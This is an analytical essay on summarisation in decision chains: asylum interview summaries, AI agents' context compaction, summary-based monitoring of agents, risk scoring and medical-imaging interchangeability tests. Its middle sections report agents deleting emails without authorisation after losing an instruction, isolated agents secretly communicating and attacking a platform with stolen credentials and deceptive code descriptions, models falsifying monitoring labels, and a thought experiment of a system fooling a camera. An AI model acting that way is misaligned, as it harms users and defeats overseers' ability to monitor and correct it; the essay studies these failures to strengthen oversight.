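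Illingworth reports from an official disclosure that specialists reviewed 203 summaries between April and July, after the launch, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that failed or raised a doubt went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the organisation's conclusion that 22% of the sample was unfit for use at the first stage and 15% at the second, compared with 9% in the pilot.

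Open Rights Group also stresses that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000 summaries in four months, extrapolated from the number of cases the ministry handles each month. The estimate is probably too high, since only 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision in September 2025.

Because only a small share of the summaries was checked, almost every one reached an official without a specialist having looked at it, whereas in the pilot specialists had read them all. The small share matters less for estimating the error rate. If the 203 checked were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first review was probably between 16% and 28%, however many summaries there were in total.

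The specialists' marking scheme makes the two failure rates hard to compare. During the pilot, summaries with missing information were withheld. Since the launch, according to the disclosure that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the most important facts are missing, but a low relevance score alone does not fail a summary. The summary of the man who hid in his aunt's flat is consistent with the transcript and useful for getting to know the case, so it could pass.

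Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 15%, about 47 summaries would include seven bad ones, and officials across the country must have received many more than 47. Some may have noticed errors but been too busy to report them. Others probably did not notice, which would be more worrying.

It is also unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. EIN reports Open Rights Group's finding that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staff turnover and many other things affect these numbers, so they don't show that the tool slowed the system, but they do make it hard to argue that its benefits are too large to justify pausing the tool for a proper test.

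Outsiders can check little of this. The Home Office has not published the instructions it gives the model. It has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the October 2026 report of a six-month investigation. In June 2026 Britain's information regulator ruled that the ministry could withhold details of how it had evaluated the pilots (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). The Home Office has not yet entered this tool in the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service and the prosecution service have entered their summarising tools.

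### The policy search tool

A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, lets an official type in a question, for instance about the risk to gay men in a particular country. It then finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's notes on that country. Those notes already condense many other reports, so the official reads a summary of a summary. According to Open Rights Group, both this tool and the one that summarises interviews run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

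The late 2024 pilot of this tool covered 270 cases that used it and 214 that did not. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that 82% of their queries returned enough information and references. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79% were confident that the answers reflected the country notes accurately, 5% were not, and 54% wanted to keep using the tool.

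Users' confidence is a poor measure of accuracy here, since they can't see which passages the tool left out. The Home Office evaluation gives no error rate for policy search answers comparable to the 9% for interview summaries. When an MP asked for error rates in April 2026, Norris repeated the figures for the interview tool and gave none for policy search (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

Every asylum office had the search tool by July 2025. *An inspection of asylum casework* found that its effectiveness and reliability "varied", and that 38% of officials surveyed had used it. Inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, which the Home Office doesn't allow. If a ministry withdrew its own tools, staff might therefore turn to general chatbots that nobody monitors.

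The search tool had at least some expert oversight in its early months. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, though it had no standard operating procedure (*Asylum*, 2026). EIN reports that by August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Stopping makes less sense here than it might for software that never changes, because the country notes change whenever conditions do.

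### The legal opinion and the minister's reply

In *Asylum*, Norris (2026) told Parliament in March that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". The April reply added that officials cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim. This is literally true, because the tool produces no verdict, score or recommendation, and a person signs every decision.

The legal opinion starts with the duty of the official who reads the tools' output. British law requires that official to consider everything relevant that the applicant has said, giving each point whatever weight it deserves. Both tools write new text for the official to read, which Open Rights Group's barristers say may "filter out" crucial information. Johari (2026) draws a similar contrast between a retrieval tool, which shows existing testimony, and a generative model, which reconstructs it.

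The barristers argue that if an official relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, the decision may be unlawful because the official failed to consider that fact. They say a factual mistake in a summary could also lead to a decision that a court would overturn for material error. They also think applicants have a right to know about the tool and to see its summary of their own words. The barristers were advising a group that campaigns against the tools, and no court has yet ruled on these arguments.

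Norris is mostly describing who makes the decision, while the barristers are mostly describing what that person knows when making it. Both can be right, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the judge makes the decision but the prosecutor influences what the judge knows.

The Home Office has also used the tool's place in the decision chain to justify less transparency. In a freedom of information reply quoted in the opinion, the ministry said it would not tell applicants about the tool because it is an additional aid and officials must still review the full transcript. Applicants can get the transcript and recording of their interview, but not the summary. They are best placed to notice if the summary leaves out a threat, but they can't check it and must rely on officials to do so.

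### The check that the reply assumes

For the minister's reply to work as a safeguard, officials have to read the transcript as well as the summary, and notice when the two disagree. Let $b$ be the share of summaries that are bad, $r$ the share of cases in which the official reads the whole transcript, and $d$ the chance that such a reader notices the problem. The share of decisions that rest on a bad summary nobody caught is then

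$$b\,(1-r\,d).$$

With $b=0.15$, $r=0.8$ and $d=0.9$, the error rate is about 4%. If only 40% of officials read the whole transcript ($r=0.4$), it rises to nearly 10%. Many of those errors would not change the outcome. The Home Office has published neither $r$ nor $d$, so outsiders cannot tell how strong its main safeguard is.

An official who reads only the summary provides almost no check on it. They might catch an invented fact that contradicts another document in the file, or a date that makes no sense, but omissions go unchecked ($r=0$).

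The time savings in the pilot are some evidence of how people used the transcript. The barristers find it hard to see how the tool could save time if officials still verify everything, and Illingworth argues that it saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That slightly overstates the case, because an official who interviewed the applicant weeks earlier may need only a reminder, and some users did describe the summary as a refresher. The typical pilot user also still spent 49 minutes, far longer than a short summary takes to read, so they must have spent a good deal of that time on the transcript. But the evaluation doesn't record whether people saved the 23 minutes by reading faster or by skipping pages.

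Pilot users also knew that the ministry was studying them. *An inspection of asylum casework* describes staff in ordinary work as stressed and facing demanding targets. In the year to spring 2025, 42% of decision-makers left. The Home Office had recruited many decision-makers without testing whether they could analyse evidence. Under those conditions, a summary of 50 pages is tempting.

The rules don't clearly require officials to compare a summary with its source, which is how they would catch an error. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) states that caseworkers need not verify the tools' output against the source. This seems to contradict Norris, who said that officials must read all the evidence, but both statements may be accurate, because someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. Reading the summary first might even make omissions harder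 to spot, just as highlighting made participants in the air traffic study overlook unmarked aircraft. An official who already believes from the summary that the applicant lived in another city without trouble may pass over the line in the transcript about never leaving the flat.

Later steps catch some of what the official misses. The Home Office's quality reviewers ask whether the official considered every document, though they don't check the summary itself. Most refused applicants can appeal to a judge, who can hear them directly. But appeals take time and help only those who bring them. The inspectors found that the Home Office's casework system had stopped passing appeal results back to the offices that made the decisions, so an official might never learn that a judge had found the missing fact.

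Officials did not necessarily do better before the tool arrived. The inspectors' case reviews, which mostly cover work without it, found that officials failed to explore important facts and assessed the evidence poorly. A summary could help a tired reader keep track of a long interview, and the barristers accept that reducing officials' mental workload might improve decisions. They suggest an index instead, which would list, for example, the paragraphs where the applicant mentions torture. An index can also miss a paragraph, but it directs the official to the applicant's own words. Including references in the current summaries would provide some of the same benefit.

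The borders inspectorate may look into the tools next. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing its topics for 2027, though it would not confirm which topics it is considering. An inspector could estimate $r$ from computer logs that show which pages of a transcript officials open and for how long. To estimate $d$, the Home Office could give officials closed cases with summaries that lack one decisive fact and count how many officials notice the omission.

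## Summaries used by AI agents and by the people who supervise AI

An asylum official who doubts a summary can open the transcript, but an AI agent often has nothing to check its summary against, because the summary has replaced its record of what happened. People who supervise many agents at once can open the records but also rely on summaries, because the records are too long to read.

### How an agent loses an instruction

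An agent is a language model that uses tools, for instance to read and delete emails, over many steps. At each step the model reads the history of the session, including the user's instructions and the tools' output. When the history nears the limit of what the model can read, the software has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary alone. Developers call this context compaction.

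Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the rule as follows. Let $\ell(H)$ be the length of the history $H$ in tokens (word fragments) and $L$ the model's limit. The software compacts when

$$\ell(H)\ge \alpha L,$$

where $\alpha$ was about 0.8 in most of their tests. Histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of about the same length, so an instruction has much more competition for space in a long session.

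In one of their sessions, an instruction dropped out like this:

1. The user asked the agent to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to.
2. The agent read emails page by page, and the history filled up.
3. The software asked a summariser to preserve what the agent needed to continue, such as its goal, its progress and the next steps. A standing rule is none of these.
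4. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.
5. The user told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails.

Deleting emails was a sensible way to continue the task the summary described. Nothing in the summary indicated that a rule was missing, so the omission was a silent error for the agent.

### The OpenClaw case

Wang and colleagues modelled their experiment on a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Goldman (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent then lost her instruction. She told it three times in three minutes to stop, then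 ran to the computer to shut it down.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, Goldman reports a whole deleted inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest, because the explanation rests on Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to "be proactive" and said she might have missed some. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

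### How often rules survive compaction

Experiments give better evidence. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 460 emails, let it compact its history into a summary in each of 20 sessions, and then continued each session five times, using a different phrase each time. None of the phrases authorised deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. It did so in two of the 25 continuations where the summary kept the rule against unauthorised deletion, and in 28 of the 75 where it did not. These rates are rough because the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries.

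Restating the rule straight after compaction reduced the deletions to 13 in 100. In one of those failures, the agent asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

In a larger test, the team inserted 15 different instructions into long histories. The compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. They did only slightly better with 126 real requirements from software issue reports, of which the best method kept 28.6%. A model working from these summaries still chose the compliant option at least 80% of the time, compared with at least 93% when it saw the requirement again. Many lost rules therefore do no harm, because the model would have complied anyway. The team did not test flagship models, some of which can hold a million tokens and need to compact less often.

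Summarizing an agent's history most endangers the rules that training has not already taught the model to follow. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. No model broke a rule while the full history was visible, but they broke rules in 30% of trials after the history was summarized. Violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. The increase was only six points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because training already makes models refuse requests that violate them.

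Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of 15 trials in which the acting model broke a company rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries but broke the rule in about half of the trials when it worked from another model's. The acting model matters too, since DeepSeek's summaries led to fewer violations when Claude acted on them. But a regulator who tested only the acting model, which is closest to the decision, would miss most of the difference between the 7% and 53% violation rates.

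Agents compact long sessions repeatedly. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that did so eight times during one research task. If a rule had an independent 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would survive all eight only 43% of the time.

Developers can avoid this by keeping rules separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list any standing instructions, then attached the list to the summary. The list included 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions. Compliance rose from about 54%, little better than choosing at random between the two options offered, to between 93% and 96%. Chen copied the rules back in unchanged after compaction, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main experiment.

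A lock on the delete tool would also work, since the software could require the user's approval whatever the agent remembers. This supports the position rule, because a check just before the action makes the earlier loss harmless. But a lock only works for rules that software can enforce, and it can't easily enforce an instruction to check every claim against its original source.

### Summaries of summaries

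The research task with eight compactions generated 13 million tokens, 89% of which came from sub-agents doing work the main agent had delegated. No supervisor can read that much for every task. One solution is to summarise in levels, so that people read a summary of many other summaries.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of this with novels. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books it trained on averaged over 100,000 words. Software split each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries until one was left. People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing its attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just read, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. Training data for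 whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than human ones.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps that produced them, because errors from every level ended up in the final text. A question-answering program did better with the summaries one level below the top than with the final one. Those summaries were longer in total, so the gap probably reflects lost detail as much as error.

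Some errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, given only that section, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage of the method that anyone can find such a mistake by tracing the summaries back to the original text, though omissions are harder to find, as they are in any summary.

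They also worried about themes that build up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Supervisors of agents face the same problem. Suppose each of 30 agents opens one file that has nothing to do with its task. If every first-level summary omits this as trivial, the second-level summaries can't show that it happened 30 times.

### Monitoring agents at work

Anthropic used two-level summaries to watch for misuse after October 2024, when it let its model Claude operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how a model first condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens, then summarises many of these summaries together, usually for a single user. One request to click a button looks harmless, but hundreds may show that someone is running a click farm to defraud advertisers. The system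 also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its list of harms did not specifically cover them.

Staff compared first-level summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether a use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. If a report draws on 300 interactions, a 2% failure rate means about six summaries lack something important. Such omissions hardly matter for detecting a click farm, whose activity recurs across many interactions, but they could hide a single dangerous request.

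The second level was harder to measure. Reviewers read the report on a user and, if it suggested misuse, checked the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable. But this procedure is better at catching false alarms than missed harms, because reviewers didn't check the original interactions when a report looked innocent.

Later tools follow the same approach. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a program that supervises a computer-using agent by checking whether it is straying from its task. The program reads short text summaries of earlier steps instead of the screenshots. Transect, from the UK AI Security Institute, has models label what an agent was doing at each stage and links every label to the matching part of the log.

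The hardest test so far was a summer 2026 investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated but had found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators relied heavily on AI analysts, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

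One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

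Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the investigators did not notice parts of the story they now consider key until almost the end, partly because they received fuller data late. METR believes careful human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

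### The camera in the vault

Nothing selected for the errors in those examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a worse possibility, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of devices. The system considers many plans, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out the plan whose video people would rate highest. People judge only the video because the plans are too complicated for them to follow.

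Let $w$ be the true state of the vault, $g(w)$ the video and $V$ the rating people give it. The system chooses the plan $a$ that maximises

$$V\big(g(w_a)\big),$$

which contains the diamond only through the picture. Suppose one plan keeps the diamond safe and on camera 95% of the time, and another leaves the camera showing a diamond 99% of the time, whether or not the diamond is there. The system picks the second plan, and it needs no wish to deceive anyone. Similarly, if developers reward agents for work that looks good in a summary, training may favour whatever harm the summary leaves out.

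Christiano and colleagues want to ask the system what it knows, since it must represent the missing diamond to predict the video correctly. People can train its answers only on cases where they know the truth. In those cases, a model that reports what happened and a model that reports what a viewer would believe give the same answers. They differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the answer matters. A summariser trained on people's ratings could likewise learn to report what its readers would believe instead of what happened.

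The vault is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often this happens. METR found no specific case of its analysts lying but could not rule it out. One of Anthropic's four case studies from July 2026 is about models that falsified AI-monitoring labels.

### Raw logs and second opinions

Christiano and colleagues agree that installing more cameras is a sensible response, but they think it might fail against a sufficiently capable system, and they don't want safety to depend on adding ever more sensors. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, whereas a supervisor of present systems can reasonably accept a weaker guarantee.

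Spot checks against raw logs are one such method. If a share $f$ of summaries hides a problem and someone compares $n$ random summaries with their logs, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Checking 60 summaries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one if one in 20 is bad, but only a 6% chance if one in 1,000 is. These figures assume that the reader recognises the problem, but METR's investigators found excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context.

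Supervisors can also use several summarisers and look into their disagreements. Transect supports this, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between models doesn't show that a label is correct. Showing that requires comparing the label with something like an expert's validated judgment. Models may share blind spots, and the choice of model can also undermine independence. For example, METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation.

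Some evidence needs no summariser. Transect copies certain events, such as messages from the human operator, straight from the log. A count of deleted emails could also come straight from the log. It would not explain the agent's reasons, but a supervisor who saw 200 deletions in the log and none in the summary would know to look further.

### Position when the supervisor reads the summary

The case for overseeing early steps lightly assumes that later checks catch a fraction $c$ of errors. A supervisor who reads summaries is one of those checks. If the summaries show a share $q$ of harmful actions, and the supervisor recognises a share $d$ of the ones shown, then

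$$c=q\,d.$$

With $q=0.9$ and $d=0.8$, the supervisor catches 72% of harmful actions. If an update to the summariser lowers $q$ to 0.5, the supervisor catches 40%, and the share that gets through rises from 28% to 60%. This happens for every supervised agent at once, although none of them has changed.

A monitoring summariser doesn't stand between an agent and its action, so its distance $k$ from the decision has no clear value. A position rule could easily treat it as a reporting tool that needs little scrutiny. The supervisor's later check doesn't justify light oversight of the summariser, because the supervisor sees only what the summariser reports.

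Having a person check every summary against the full log would defeat the purpose of summarising. Instead, the developer can test the summariser before release and after each update by running it on logs in which experts have already marked the harmful actions, and counting how many of those actions the summaries mention. This gives an estimate of $q$, which a supervisor can't get from the summaries alone.

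## Criteria that could replace or supplement position

A regulator could judge any system in a decision chain by what its errors cause and whether anyone notices them, as a developer would when testing a monitoring summariser. The table applies six such criteria to the denoiser in the CT chain.

| Criterion | Question about the denoiser | When someone can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | What happens to a patient with an untreated metastasis? | Before release |
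| Error rate | How often does the software hide a finding? | Partly before release, through tests |
| Later detection | How often does a radiologist notice that a finding is missing? | In experiments with readers, then in use |
| Original kept and consulted | Does the hospital store the noisy image, and does anyone open it? | Storage at installation, consultation only in use |
| Number of decisions fed | How many scans and diagnoses depend on the software? | Mostly in use |
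| Influence on outcomes | How often would the treatment differ without it? | In experiments, then in use |

These criteria can conflict. A spell-checker affects millions of documents but rarely harms anyone, and a detector that is often wrong may do little damage if radiologists correct its errors. A regulator therefore needs a way to combine the criteria.

### Scores for severity, occurrence and detection

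Engineers in aerospace and car manufacturing use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which possible failures to deal with, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps:

1. A team from several professions chooses a high-risk process and draws it as a flowchart.
2. The team lists the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects.
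3. It scores each failure for severity ($S$), probability of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), usually from 1 to 10.
4. It multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, $\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D$.
5. It recommends ways to reduce the risks.

The detection score matters most for decision chains. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital study of tissue samples sent to pathologists during surgery, bases this score on how likely staff are to notice a failure before it reaches the next step or causes harm. A silent error would score close to 10 wherever in the chain it happened.

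Suppose a team gives a missed metastasis 9 for severity. It gives the detector 6 for occurrence and 4 for detection, and the denoiser 4 for occurrence and 9 for detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the detector a risk priority number of 216 and the denoiser 324, so the denoiser gets priority although it is further from the decision.

These scores are only ordinal, however. A score of 8 is worse than a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team redrew its occurrence scale so that the detector's 6 became a 10 and the denoiser's 4 stayed the same, the detector would still rank as the more error-prone of the two, and neither system would have changed. But the detector's RPN would rise to 360, moving it to first place.

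Shebl and colleagues list further problems, drawing on earlier work by Bowles. A mild, frequent failure scored 3, 8 and 8 has an RPN of 192, and so does a serious, rare one scored 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity adds 64 to the first RPN but only 24 to the second. Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) also criticises using RPNs to choose which problem to work on. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that two car industry associations dropped the RPN from their joint handbook in 2019 and replaced it with a table that assigns one of three priorities to each combination of scores.

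A table avoids the faulty arithmetic, but a team can only score the failures it thinks of. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with 22 incidents from the hospitals' own database. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident, but people who knew the process well had still overlooked omissions. A team analysing a summariser could likewise list invented facts and forget omitted ones.

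FMEA also examines components one at a time, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out. It may therefore miss failures that arise from interactions between components, such as a denoiser update that makes an unchanged detector less accurate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and includes some failures of this kind, such as a change in a document collection that directly affects a system's answers. It also lists automation bias and weak control over software changes among the conditions that affect whether people detect a failure.

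### Counting the errors that nobody catches

Multiplication makes sense when the numbers are real frequencies, as in the formula for expected harm, $H$. Over $N$ cases with an error rate $e$, and with $c$ now the share of errors that all the later steps together catch, the number of undetected errors is

$$U=N\,e\,(1-c).$$

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a detector and a denoiser on 100,000 scans. The detector errs on 3,000 scans (3%), and radiologists catch 70% of those errors, leaving 900. The denoiser hides a finding in 1,000 scans (1%), but radiologists catch 5% of those errors, leaving 950. Although the denoiser makes a third as many errors as the detector, slightly more remain undetected.

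In general, writing $T$ for the transforming system and $J$ for the judging system, the transforming system leaves more undetected errors over the same cases when

$$\frac{e_T}{e_J}>\frac{1-c_J}{1-c_T}.$$

In the example, the left side is about 0.333 and the right side is about 0.316. If nobody caught the denoiser's errors, its error rate would have to be below 30% of the detector's for it to leave fewer uncaught errors than the detector.

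Keeping the original image changes the result only if people use it. As with the asylum transcripts, let $r$ be the share of originals that people open, here at random, and $d$ the chance that they then notice the problem. The number of errors left by the denoiser becomes

$$N\,e_T\,(1-c_T)(1-r\,d).$$

If radiologists open 20% of the originals and notice half of the hidden findings in them, 855 errors remain, which is fewer than the detector leaves. If nobody opens the originals, all 950 remain. Radiologists would have to look at 20,000 extra images to find 95 hidden findings, or about 210 images for each one. That much checking may be worthwhile for cancer and wasteful for a routine letter.

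Small changes to the other figures can also reverse the order:

| Version of the example | Detector errors left | Denoiser errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 900 | 950 |
| Radiologists catch 60% of the detector's errors | 1,200 | 950 |
| The detector errs in 4% of scans | 1,200 | 950 |
| The denoiser hides a finding in 0.5% of scans | 900 | 475 |
| Radiologists catch 15% of the denoiser's errors | 900 | 850 |
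| The hospital runs the detector on only 20,000 of the scans | 180 | 950 |

The detector is worse than the denoiser if radiologists catch less than about 68% of its errors, which could easily happen because of automation bias. A real denoiser may also hide far fewer findings than this one, as the liver study by Njølstad and colleagues suggests. The last row is more robust, because a denoiser usually processes every scan from a machine while a liver detector reads only some of them.

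The count weights all undetected errors equally. To estimate harm, we multiply it by the stakes $s$ and by the share $m$ of undetected errors that change the final decision. Suppose half of the detector's remaining errors would change a patient's treatment but only a third of the denoiser's would, perhaps because the denoiser mostly loses tiny lesions in patients who have several larger ones. The detector would then cause 450 wrong treatments and the denoiser about 317. A regulator can't get $m$ from image tests alone, because $m$ depends on what the treatment team does with the image.

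### Measuring the decision-change rate

The decision-change rate is the share of cases in which the final decision differs when the original input replaces the transformed one. Researchers can measure it by giving the originals to some readers and the transformed versions of the same cases to others, keeping everything else the same. They should use separate readers because a radiologist who has already seen a metastasis on one version will look for it on the other.

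Separate readers disagree even when they see the same thing. In *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) compared a standard set of spine images with a simplified set. Neither set involved AI, but the same comparison can be made for AI. Readers using different sets disagreed 9.3% of the time on whether a patient had focal bone marrow abnormalities, only slightly more than the 8.3% for readers who both used the standard set.

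Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, recommend subtracting this ordinary disagreement, an approach called interchangeability. If $D_{OT}$ is the rate of disagreement between a reader of the original and a reader of the transformed version, and $D_{OO}$ is the rate between two readers of the original, then

$$\text{excess disagreement}=D_{OT}-D_{OO}.$$

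For the bone marrow question, the excess is about one percentage point. The method doesn't need an independent source of truth, which makes it useful for conditions such as a worn spine, because surgeons seldom operate on them and so seldom confirm what the images show. But it doesn't show whether a change is harmful or helpful. Researchers need a reference standard to determine that, such as biopsy results or an expert panel with access to all the available information.

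Suppose, again with invented figures, that the right answer is known for 1,000 patients. The table compares one reader's decision from the original image with a second reader's decision from either the same original or the denoised version.

| What the second reader sees | Same decision | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Wrong in a different way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 920 | 38 | 38 | 4 |
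| Denoised version | 890 | 65 | 40 | 5 |

Decisions change in 11% of cases, but readers of the same original differ in 8%, so the excess is three percentage points, or 30 patients. Of those 30 extra changes, 27 turn a right decision into a wrong one and two turn a wrong decision into a right one. Researchers who treated the original reader's decisions as correct would have counted all 110 changes as errors, including 40 that were corrections.

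*Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* compared pathologists' diagnoses of 1,592 cases from glass slides under a microscope with their diagnoses from digital scans of the same slides. The same pathologist's two diagnoses agreed 93.9% of the time, so about 6% changed, but accuracy was only 0.75 percentage points lower with the digital scans. Most of the changes must therefore have been ordinary variation or have cancelled out. A rule that raised oversight whenever more than 5% of diagnoses changed would have done so here, for a change of format that barely affected accuracy.

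AI reconstruction has done fairly well on the same kind of test. In *Diagnostic interchangeability of deep convolutional neural networks reconstructed knee MR images*, scans with 6-fold acceleration produced an excess disagreement of between −2.5 and 3.0 percentage points, depending on the part of the knee and the network. The weaker network's images also passed, although readers rated only 60% of them as acceptable or better, so an image's appearance was again a poor guide to the decisions readers made from it. The confidence interval for the worst result reached 6.1 points, which would have failed the five-point limit that Zanchi and colleagues set. Omoumi and Obuchowski therefore want researchers to set the limit before they see any data.

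They also warn that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove two methods are equivalent, since a test on pooled results can easily miss small but important differences. NYU Langone describes an experiment in which radiologists' evaluations of standard and AI-accelerated knee scans from 108 patients did not differ significantly. That is encouraging, but interchangeability is a stricter test, which *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* applied with six radiologists reviewing each examination.

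These studies need many comparisons because the errors are rare. If readers ordinarily disagree 8% of the time, a study with 80% power needs, by a standard calculation, about 1,500 comparisons of each kind to detect an excess of three percentage points, and about 12,000 to detect an excess of one point. Researchers can save effort by choosing difficult cases, such as lesions under 5 mm, but they will then find a higher rate than in everyday work. Testing takes less effort when the next reader is a program. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) had language models judge the relevance of documents from summaries and from the full texts, and a developer can repeat this kind of test after every update. It does not show how a person would react to the same summary.

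Asking people whether a system influenced them is easier still, but much less reliable. In *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, raters judged that AI drafts of pre-anaesthetic assessments would improve decisions in 34.5% of ratings, worsen them in 16.5% and make no difference in 49%. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *First Impressions* that such opinions about influence can be wrong. They had 278 people rate four Amazon products after reading a description, and again after each of an AI summary and a set of user reviews. The summary changed ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%.

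The order of the sources mattered even more. The researchers estimated that a summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it after. An experiment that shows readers the original and then the summary would underestimate the effect of a summary that officials normally read first. This before-and-after design suits recommendations better than summaries. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians proposed a treatment plan for a patient with chest pain before an AI system advised them, and could then revise it.

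Researchers also have to make sure that the transformed version adds no facts. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) used summaries written only from headlines and snippets that the control group also saw, so any difference in attitudes came from the summary itself.

### Safeguards for different steps

Because systems hide their errors in different ways, a safeguard that works for one step may be useless at another.

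| Step | Error that is hard to notice | Safeguard most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | A lost or invented lesion | The original image, and detection tests at the lowest recommended dose |
| Ranking and retrieval | A relevant item below the cut-off | A list of the next items, and test questions with known exceptions |
| Summarising | A missing fact | Audits against the full file, and review by the person it describes |
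| Detecting or scoring | A missed finding, or a score that people trust too much | A search by the reader before the output appears |

Most of these criteria depend on access to the original material. According to an AI summary of a patient's record in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, doctors had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse. A clinician who checked the full record saw that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The invented reason was so plausible that the error could be found only by checking the record.

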